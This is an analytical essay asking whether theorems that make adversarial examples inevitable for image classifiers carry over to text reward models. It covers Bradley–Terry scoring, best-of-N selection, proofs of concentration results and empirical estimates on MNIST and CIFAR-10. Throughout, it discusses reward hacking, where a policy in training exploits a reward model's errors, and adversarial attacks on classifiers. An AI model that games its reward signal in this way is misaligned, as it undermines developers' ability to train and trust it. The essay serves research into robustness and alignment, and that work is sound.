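# Do the theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable for images apply to text reward models?

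## Reward models, adversarial examples and the argument at issue

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict human preference. Developers use these scores as a less expensive substitute for human judges when shaping what a language model writes. An adversarial input is one, found through manual or automated search, that a learned model judges wrongly. Such inputs are best known from image recognition, where a change too small for the eye to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. In 2018 and 2019, researchers proved several theorems showing that these errors are unavoidable under certain conditions. If images come from a distribution with a particular geometric property, and the classifier makes some mistakes, then nearly every image has a misjudged image close by.

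Like image classifiers, text reward models take high-dimensional inputs and make mistakes, so the theorems might cover them too. If so, better training might never make a text reward model safe to optimise against. Whether either conclusion follows depends on premises that researchers framed with images in mind.

### How a reward model works

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on training with human feedback that software turns a whole conversation into one such sequence, with marker tokens to separate the speakers. The reward model receives that sequence.

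Its training data are comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example the prompt asks why the sky is blue; one response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of responses A and B to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

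P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) as small as possible on average over the comparisons. The usual architecture is a language model with one extra linear layer, which outputs a single number at the final token. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

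The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score is wrong in itself, unlike a label of "scorpion" on a picture of a peacock. The comparisons also cover very little of the space of possible texts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute many failures of reward models to the small number of annotated examples, which means a response unlike any of them can get a high score it does not deserve.

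### Two ways of putting pressure on the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The other common use, best-of-N sampling, does not train the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling, for which Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

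Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose that a reward model badly overrates one response in a hundred, scoring it higher than any sound response could score. A single sample from the policy is then overrated 1% of the time. The best of 30 samples is overrated 26% of the time, since the chance that none of the 30 is overrated is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 74%. The general phenomenon is called reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

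Bradley–Terry scalar scorers are only one kind of reward model in use in 2026. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, divides mainstream reward models into discriminative models, which output a number directly, and generative models, which write their judgement in words, often on a pair of responses. The most common generative kind, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), is "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a developer prompts a language model to assess responses. Researchers use such judges to train models as well as to score benchmarks. In one experiment in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers aligned a 7-billion-parameter model with preferences from several sources in turn, including two scalar reward models and GPT-4o's ratings of individual responses.

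Sources disagree on which kind is more reliable. Lambert reports that generative models tend to do worse than trained scorers on tests built for reward models. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, says they generalise better to unfamiliar data, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts. None of these works describes a reward model without errors, which is what matters for the argument about inevitability. The most general theorems set no conditions on how a classifier works internally, so reasoning in prose before giving a verdict does not exempt a judge from them.

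### An adversarial image

*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by the mathematicians Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, opens with a photograph of a peacock, which the 18-layer image classifier SqueezeNet labels correctly. They then used an algorithm with access to the network's inner workings to adjust the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same photograph. SqueezeNet labelled the new version a scorpion. With other adjustments, it labelled the peacock a Rottweiler and a toaster.

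A linear classifier shows how such a small change can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. An attacker who may shift every pixel by at most ε can move the total furthest by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, or the reverse, each by ε. This moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 100,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 1 and a shift of 0.001 per pixel, the total moves by 100. Neural networks are not linear, but they respond almost linearly to small enough changes, so much the same attack works on them. Random shifts of the same size mostly fail because a random direction in high dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the damaging one, so the attacker has to search for the damaging direction.

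### The argument in four premises

The case for extending the theorems from pictures to text reward models runs as follows.

1. The inputs come from a concentrated distribution, meaning one in which almost all the probability lies within a small distance of any set that holds half of it.
2. The rule for measuring distance between inputs is fixed, and a small distance leaves the correct judgement unchanged.
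3. The base error is above zero: with no attacker present, the reward model still misjudges some share of the inputs it normally receives.
4. Optimisation finds the errors that lie nearby.

Therefore every text reward model has adversarial inputs that training will exploit.

The theorems use premise 1, premise 3 and the first half of premise 2 to prove that almost every input lies close to a misjudged one. Roughly, this is because a set of errors with appreciable probability, together with all the points a short distance from it, includes nearly every input. That distance depends on how concentrated the distribution is and how large the base error is. The second half of premise 2 and all of premise 4 are not part of this proof, and people who cite the theorems usually leave them unstated.

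Bastounis and colleagues unintentionally give an example of what goes wrong when the second half of premise 2 fails. In their example, points lie at random on a sphere in n dimensions, and the correct label is A in the northern hemisphere and B in the southern. When n is large, nearly all the points lie close to the equator. With n = 10,000, at most one point in a hundred is 0.1 or more above or below it, as measured by the first coordinate. A short step can therefore move a typical point into the other hemisphere, where even a classifier that is never wrong will give it a different label. The survey counts this as vulnerability to small perturbations, but the correct label changes too, so the step hasn't fooled the classifier.

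The missing half of the premise is easy to grant for the peacock, because anyone can see that the altered photograph still shows one. It is much less obvious for text, where deleting the word "not" changes very few tokens but can turn good advice into bad. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay about adversarial examples, raised a similar doubt about defences. Robust classifiers are usually trained on the assumption that every point within a certain distance of a labelled example shares its label, and the commenter did not think this assumption was usable for judging how good a situation is.

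Premise 4 goes from the claim that adversarial examples exist to the claim that a search will reach them. Bastounis and colleagues separate these two questions, which they call inevitability (does a small class-changing perturbation exist for a typical input?) and computability (can anyone find it in practice?). Five of the twelve results in their summary table come without an algorithm for finding the perturbation, including three that rest on concentration or isoperimetry and apply to any classifier.

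Even when a policy finds a reward model's errors, they may not be close to ordinary inputs. An attacker on an image classifier starts from a given picture and stays close to it so that nobody notices the change. A policy in training has no given response to stay close to. The KL penalty restrains the policy's distribution as a whole, but does not keep each text within a few edits of some original. An Alignment Forum post, *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, is concerned with inputs far from anything in the training data, where a reward model has had no chance to learn the right score. It calls good behaviour over that whole space a higher bar than the absence of adversarial examples. If policies find reward model errors there, a theorem about the neighbourhood of ordinary inputs could be true of text and still explain little about RLHF.

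*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between two AI alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that more computing power would not remove. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough model and enough data. The essay's author, writing six years later, thought the evidence from images leaned somewhat towards Christiano. If the inevitability argument were sound for text reward models, it would go a long way towards settling the matter in Yudkowsky's favour without any experiment. The main way to avoid that conclusion would be to reduce the base error to almost nothing.

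### Who claims what

The four premises combine two bodies of work that their authors do not combine. Bastounis and colleagues treat inevitability as something mathematicians have established under assumptions about the data, how the size of a change is measured and, in some cases, the classifier. They restrict the survey to image classifiers and small perturbations, make "no attempt" to cover other areas of AI, and admit a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation. Their advice to regulators is broader, since they argue that generally worded rules on AI reliability must take account of inevitability results. Nothing in the survey supports extending this to all AI systems, though a reader could easily take it that way. The groundwork for text is still missing because, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has yet developed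 a mathematical model that adequately describes the space of tokens and changes of meaning.

Some theorems about reward hacking sound similar but have nothing to do with concentration. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. The result does not involve distances between inputs, and it depends heavily on the set of policies. According to the companion theorem, as restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that meets a mild condition. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which shows that, as selection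 by the proxy grows stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout, which includes the case where the reward model only helps, or changes direction exactly once.

The claim that reward models in particular are exploitable has an older and more empirical source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) connected adversarial examples with learned reward functions, and warned that such a function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one dimension. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made the fuller case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argues that most plans for aligning an AI system rely on helper models to train or check the main one, and that a reward model is such a helper. Since RLHF trains the main system to raise the helper's score, exploiting the helper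 is part of the training objective. In a table of risks that it labels subjective, FAR.AI gives reinforcement learning on a learned reward model a medium ability to exploit the helper, a high incentive to do so and a high overall risk.

FAR.AI's evidence for this is a record of broken systems. It knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Image classifiers remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of work on defences. FAR.AI's own researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. Reward models for language still gave high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers add the KL penalty. The argument does not rely on the concentration theorems. The post mentions "Adversarial Spheres", an early paper on the geometry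 of such errors, once and in passing, as an example of work on why attacks persist. FAR.AI also does not call the problem permanent. It put the chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness at 35%, with "solved" meaning only that no one can practically exploit a system to catastrophic effect.

FAR.AI's argument from a track record is weaker than a theorem in one way, since the next system might break the pattern. But it is harder to refute, because it would still hold if text turned out not to be concentrated, or if changing a few tokens often changed the right answer. Either finding would defeat the four-premise argument. The record since 2023 is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and attack algorithms still consistently get around the safeguards of leading AI systems, and cites a study that found more than 60,000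 exploits against 19 of them. It adds that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes. Those attacks come from outsiders trying to get past a deployed system's safeguards, whereas attacks on a reward model usually come from the policy in training, which can collect millions of its scores.

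## How the theorems prove that misjudged inputs lie close to almost every input

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved the most general version of the result, which covers any classifier and any kind of input for which one can define a distance and a probability distribution. Other papers from the same year proved similar results for particular distributions, such as those on a sphere. The general proof takes a few lines and uses little beyond the definitions.

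### Definitions

A metric probability space consists of a set of possible inputs, a rule d that gives the distance between any two of them, and a probability distribution μ that describes which inputs turn up in normal use. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all arrays of pixel values, d the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two arrays, and μ the distribution of photographs that users submit.

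The b-expansion of a set S, written S_b, contains every point within distance b of S, including S itself. The concentration function measures how much probability an expansion can fail to reach:

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2 }.

If a set holds at least half of the probability and we expand it by b, α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can remain outside. A space is concentrated if α(b) falls almost to zero at distances that are small compared with the usual distance between two inputs.

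Not every space is like this. Suppose that the inputs form two tight clusters ten units apart, each with half of the probability. Expanding one cluster by less than ten units adds nothing from the other, so α(b) stays at 1/2 until b reaches ten.

The error region E is the set of inputs x for which the classifier's answer h(x) differs from the correct answer c(x). Its probability μ(E) is the base error, ε. The adversarial risk at distance b is μ(E_b), the probability that an input drawn from μ lies within b of an error. At b = 0, it equals the base error.

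### The general theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.2 of Mahloujifar and colleagues has two parts.

1. If ε > α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
2. Under the same condition, for any further distance b₂, all inputs except a share of at most α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

To prove part 1, suppose it is false, so at most half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. The remaining inputs form a set S that has probability at least one half, and each of them is farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of the concentration function, expanding S by b₁ gives a set with probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. The error region has probability ε, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1 and the sets must overlap. Some error therefore lies within b₁ of a member of S, which contradicts the definition of S.

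Proving part 2 takes one more expansion. The inputs within b₁ of an error hold more than half of the probability, so expanding that set by b₂ leaves out a probability of at most α(b₂). Every input in the expanded set is within b₂ of a point that is within b₁ of an error, so it is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's architecture, its training or the shape of its error region E. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that E could stand for any undesired event, not only a wrong label. The misjudged inputs near a typical input are already counted in the base error, and the theorem only shows that they cannot all be far away. If the base error is zero, E is empty and the theorem does not apply.

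### The Gaussian case

Suppose that each input has 150,528 coordinates, the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and that each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Distance is Euclidean. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a distance b. The concentration function is therefore exactly α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b.

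With a base error of 1%, Part 1 requires α(b₁) < 0.01, which holds when b₁ exceeds about 2.33. So half of all inputs lie within about 2.33 standard deviations of an error. To cover at least 99% of inputs, b₂ must also be about 2.33, and adding the unrounded values gives a total distance of about 4.65 standard deviations.

These distances are small compared with the length of a typical input. The squared length of an input is the sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each, so its length is close to √150,528, or 388. Two independent inputs are about 549 apart. A change of 2.33 is 0.6% of the typical length, and a change of 4.65 is 1.2%. If the smaller change were spread evenly over the coordinates, it would shift each one by 0.006 standard deviations.

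The numbers come from the case where the errors fill a half-space. Suppose the classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and increasing that coordinate by at most 2.33 turns any of them into an error. No other set of errors with the same probability is farther from the rest of the inputs. If the errors are scattered, typical inputs are closer to an error.

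The required distance does not depend on the number of coordinates. In one dimension it is still 2.33, which is large compared with a typical input's distance from zero, 0.8. With more dimensions, typical inputs lie farther from zero, so a change of 2.33 becomes small by comparison.

Reducing the base error helps surprisingly little, as these figures for the same inputs show.

| Base error | Half of inputs are within | 99% of inputs are within | Share of typical length |
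|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 | 0.6% and 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 | 1.0% and 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.2% and 1.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 1.5% and 2.1% |

Reducing the classifier's error rate by a factor of ten million increases the distance from the median input to the nearest error by less than a factor of three. For half of the inputs to be at least 10% of their length away from any error, a developer would have to reduce the error rate to roughly 10⁻³²⁹ and arrange the remaining errors in the best possible shape.

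### Lévy families

The Gaussian is one example of a large class. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of metric probability spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration functions satisfy

αₙ(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n)

for constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. Here the unit of distance is chosen so that typical distances stay near 1 as n grows. Putting this bound into Theorem 3.2 shows that all but a share γ of the inputs lie within

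b = (√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂ · n)

of an error, up to an arbitrarily small margin. For a fixed base error, the distance shrinks like 1/√n. It still shrinks to zero if the base error itself falls as n grows, provided that it falls more slowly than exponentially.

Mahloujifar and colleagues print a smaller distance in their Theorem 3.7, with both logarithms under a single root, but their proof supports only the sum of two roots. The printed distance is too small for the Gaussian, which satisfies the definition with k₁ = k₂ = 1/2. For ε = γ = 1%, the formula gives 3.96 standard deviations, but if the errors form a half-space, only 95% of inputs lie within that distance of an error, not 99%. The mistake affects a constant but not the 1/√n rate.

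Known normal Lévy families include the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, the rotations of n-dimensional space, and the permutations of n items. They also include sequences of independent symbols when distance is the number of positions that differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that "natural" spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. That impression comes from the spaces mathematicians study, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images form a concentrated space.

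### Four theorems with more specific assumptions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies an artificial task in which a classifier must decide which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point came from. Because of the gap between them, the two spheres together are not concentrated at distances below 0.3, just like the two clusters above. Each sphere is concentrated on its own, so the theorem treats them separately. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Errors are farthest away on average when they form a spherical cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions, even a cap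 with 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most of the surface lies.

They also trained networks on the task with n = 500. One network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A search that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. For a base error of one in ten million, the theorem would allow an average distance of up to about 0.23, so the errors were closer than it requires. A simpler network, whose form suits the task, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. It had no adversarial examples, although the spheres had just as many dimensions, so in this setting concentration doesn't produce them without a base error.

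*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g produces each image from a latent vector, which is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the latent vector makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest form of this condition, moving the latent vector by t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L. The latent vectors are concentrated because they are Gaussian, and the images are concentrated too because the generator is smooth.

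Their theorem needs no base error. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, the probability that a change of size at most η alters its prediction is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling so that images are as long on average as their latent vectors, a typical image has length at least √(d − 1). The size of a change relative to the image therefore depends on the number of latent dimensions, d, not the number of pixels. With L = 1 and a million latent dimensions, a change of 2L is 0.2% of the length of a typical image, but with 100 latent dimensions it is 20%, which a viewer might well notice. A classifier is most robust when its classes correspond to half-spaces in the latent space.

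Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, worked with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They did not assume that the images themselves are concentrated in the sense of the function α. They assumed that the images of a class do not crowd too densely into any part of the cube. If U is the highest density that the class reaches, relative to an even spread over the cube, and the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is misclassified or lies within Euclidean distance b of a point with another label, with probability at least

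1 − U · exp(−2πb²) / (2πb).

The proof uses the concentration of measure in the cube itself. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so their b-expansion covers nearly all of it. The safe members of the class lie in the tiny volume left over, so their total probability is at most that volume times U.

"Concentrated" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Concentration of measure makes a distribution vulnerable, whereas a class concentrated in a very small region has a large U, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about it. When n = 150,528, the cube's diagonal is 388. If a class fills half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 99.9% of its members lie within distance 1 of another label. If instead every pixel of the class is confined to half of its range, U is 2 to the power 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until b reaches about 129, a third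 of the diagonal.

The guarantee also depends on the metric. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the theorem for the cube guarantees almost nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point to sets that come close to this weak bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. They also list ways to avoid these limits, such as letting the classifier answer "don't know" for most of the cube. Because the limits depend on the data, the attacker and the metric, they call the question in their title "ill-posed".

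Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, brought much of this under one condition, which each class must satisfy separately. It is a transportation-cost inequality. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in a class. For any other distribution ν, the cheapest way of rearranging μ into ν must move probability over a root-mean-square distance of at most

σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and σ is a constant that Dohmatob describes as the natural noise level of the class.

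To apply this to errors, let ν be μ restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate on the class is ε, the divergence is ln(1/ε). The optimal rearrangement of μ into ν moves every input of the class to an error, so the root-mean-square distance to the nearest error is at most σ√(2 ln(1/ε)). For ε = 1%, that is 3.03σ. Beyond this critical distance, the share of inputs that are safe, meaning that they have no error within the given distance, falls off at a Gaussian rate. At 6.07σ, at most 1% are safe. The exact figures for a Gaussian were 2.33σ and 4.65σ, so these more general bounds are about 30% larger.

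Each special case follows from its value of σ. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, σ is about r/√n, which gives the rate that Gilmer and colleagues found. For a smooth generator with standard normal inputs, σ is L. For a uniform distribution over the cube, σ is about 0.4 in every dimension. Dohmatob calls the earlier results "very special cases", which somewhat overstates what the derivation covers for the cube, since it assumes a uniform density and Shafahi and colleagues allow any bounded one.

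A separate line of work assumes random weights instead of a concentrated input distribution, and shows that a network with random weights very probably has an adversarial example near any given input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends this work to convolutional networks.

| Work | Assumption about inputs | Assumption about the classifier | What a short step reaches |
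|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated space | base error above α(b₁) | a misjudged input |
| Gilmer and colleagues | even distribution on each sphere | some errors on the sphere | a misjudged input |
| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | no class has more than half of the inputs | a different prediction |
| Shafahi and colleagues | bounded density on a sphere or cube | the class gets at most half of the space | a label other than the original's correct one |
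| Dohmatob | transportation-cost inequality within each class | some errors on the class | a label other than the original's correct one |

### Three definitions of a successful attack

The entries in the last column of the table are not equivalent. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups existing definitions by what they compare with the classifier's output on the changed input. Here, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

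- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier misjudges the changed input.
- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier answers differently from before, rightly or wrongly.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer on the changed input differs from the correct answer for the original.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the correct answer is the same for x and x′. Both conditions hold for an altered photograph that still shows a peacock, and researchers who work with images can usually ignore the differences between the definitions. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a simple learning problem, in which the correct answer is "yes" when certain bits of the input are all 1, and found that the definitions sometimes give significantly different amounts of risk. They recommend the error-region definition because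 it is the only one that guarantees a mistake in general.

The hemisphere example from the survey by Bastounis and colleagues shows how much the definitions can differ. In this example, nearly all points lie close to the equator that separates the two labels. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the first coordinate, x₁, the height above the equator, averages 1/n. With n = 10,000, x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and 99% of points are within about 0.026 of the equator.

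For a perfect classifier, a step of 0.026 succeeds against 99% of points under the prediction-change definition, because it carries them over the equator and the classifier changes its answer. The corrupted-instance definition gives the same result, since the new answer differs from the correct label of the original point. Under the error-region definition, the adversarial risk is zero at every distance, because a perfect classifier has no error region. The "vulnerability" under the other two definitions is a property of the task, and removing it would make the classifier wrong.

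The choice of definition affects how much some of the four theorems prove. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so they need no base error. They point out that if images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small changes would fool people too, on any task that sorts the images into classes. They conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images do not come from such a generator. Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that Fawzi's proof also gives an error-region result, but that result needs a base error, as the other theorems do.

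Shafahi et al. and Dohmatob both use the corrupted-instance definition. In the cube, the changed input may be a point that no class ever produces, so it may have no correct label. Dohmatob's theorem avoids this problem when the inputs of a class occupy a surface that doesn't meet the surface of any other class, and the change stays on that surface. The changed input then still belongs to the class, so a different label is a real error. This is true of the concentric spheres but not of Gaussian classes, which overlap because each spreads over the whole space.

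The error-region definition can count a change to an input as a success even when the classifier's answer stays the same. Suppose the hemisphere classifier places its boundary slightly too far north, at x₁ = 0.00025 instead of 0. With n = 10,000, it misjudges about 1% of points, all in a thin band just north of the equator, which it assigns to the south. Nearly every point on the sphere is a short step from this band, as the general theorem implies. For a point in the north, the step changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong, much as in the altered photograph of the peacock. For a point in the south, the step changes the correct answer but not the classifier's answer, so the other two definitions count it as a failure.

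*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a deliberate attack of this kind on the concentric spheres, against a classifier that ignores some of the coordinates. The attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and scales up only the ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere. Its correct label is now different, but the classifier still gives the old answer. Ordinary testing may not reveal this flaw. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 dimensions a model could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still err only about once in 10¹⁴ points.

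Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a misjudged input near almost every input, but the correct judgements of the two may differ. A reward model's mistake could be giving a high score to a bad response that resembles a good one.

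## Whether natural images meet the concentration assumption

The theorems assume that inputs are concentrated. None of them proves this for photographs, and researchers who tried to check have mostly found evidence against it. Extending the argument to text may therefore mean starting from a premise that nobody has established even for images.

### Density and resolution

The bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for the cube depends on U, the highest density that a class reaches. The published formula guarantees adversarial examples at shorter distances than the proof supports. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that the exponent should be −πb², not −2πb², which makes the guaranteed distances about 1.4 times as long. For the class that confines every pixel to half of its range, the smallest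 distance at which the formula guarantees anything rises from 129 to about 182, nearly half of the cube's diagonal.

Real images probably have a much larger U than that. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images of a class may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube. Such a surface has no volume, which makes U infinite and the bound vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can, at least in theory, give the class some volume by adding a little random noise to every pixel, then apply the theorem to the noisy images.

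This makes U finite but still enormous. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. If the noise shifts each value by up to 0.05 in either direction, a single image becomes a tiny cube with a density of 10³⁰⁷². If the class is spread evenly over a trillion such cubes that do not overlap, the density falls to 10³⁰⁶⁰. The theorem then guarantees nothing until b reaches about 47, or 85% of the diagonal.

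Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether resolution itself affects vulnerability. They enlarged the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the distance within which every classifier must be vulnerable. It also doubles the length of the image vector, so this distance stays the same relative to the image. Networks trained in the ordinary way still became easier to fool at higher resolution, which must be a weakness of the training because the relative distance had not changed. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, removed this effect. Attacks then had to be about twice as large at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and about twice as large again at 112 by 112.

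In another test, Shafahi and colleagues compared the 56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to a lower U for CIFAR-10, because photographs vary in more complex ways than digits. But they did not measure U for either dataset, and they compared particular networks, whereas the theorem concerns the best possible classifier. They concede that nobody can know the exact properties of real image distributions.

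### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate concentration from a data set. The method looks for the set, among all those with probability at least ε, whose b-expansion has the lowest probability. The probability of that expansion is the lowest adversarial risk possible for any classifier with a base error of at least ε.

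Nobody can search all sets, and a search over very flexible sets will fit the sampled images and fail on new ones. The researchers saw this happen when they used a neural network to define the set, so they used simple shapes instead. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the candidate error regions are everything outside a collection of T boxes. For Euclidean distance, they are collections of T balls. The researchers proved that the best value within these families converges to the true one if T grows and the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴.

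To place the boxes, their algorithm ranks images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups those in the densest areas into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The errors then fall outside the boxes, among unusual images with few others nearby. Apart from sampling error, this method can overestimate the lowest possible risk but not underestimate it, because a better search might find a region that expands less.

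They compared their estimates with the best robustly trained networks of the time.

| Images and largest change | Trained network: base error, error under attack | Best error region found: size, size after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.20%, 10.70% | 1.35%, 8.28% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.00%, 20.00% | 1.08%, 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.70%, 52.96% | 14.22%, 29.21% |

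On MNIST, when the change to each pixel is capped, the network comes close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" why existing classifiers are vulnerable.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much lower limits using a simpler shape, the half-space, which is the optimal error region for a standard Gaussian. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, and a short formula gives the distance from any image to its boundary, so the algorithm only has to search for a good direction. Images should vary a lot along that direction compared with how far the attacker can push them. The algorithm computes the principal components, the directions in which the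 data vary most, raises their entries to various powers and keeps the best result.

In a test on artificial data, the half-space method came much closer to the theoretical minimum than the 2019 method did. Each input was 784 independent standard normal values, and the attacker could shift each value by up to 1. If an error region has 5% of the probability, expanding it to include every input the attacker could move into it raises that to at least 25.95%. The half-space method estimated this minimum as 26.37%, and the 2019 method estimated it as 89.75%.

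The estimates for images fell too. On CIFAR-10, with a base error of about 5% and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the lowest estimated risk dropped from 18.13% to 6.28%. On MNIST, with a base error of about 1% and a limit of 0.3, it dropped from 7.24% to 1.75%. Adversarial risk can never be lower than the base error, so these figures leave very little for concentration to explain, and Prescott and colleagues call it "not an important factor" on these benchmarks. Trained networks have improved since then, but their risk is still far above the estimated minimum. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a 2023 network that fails on about 29% of CIFAR-10 images under the same attack.

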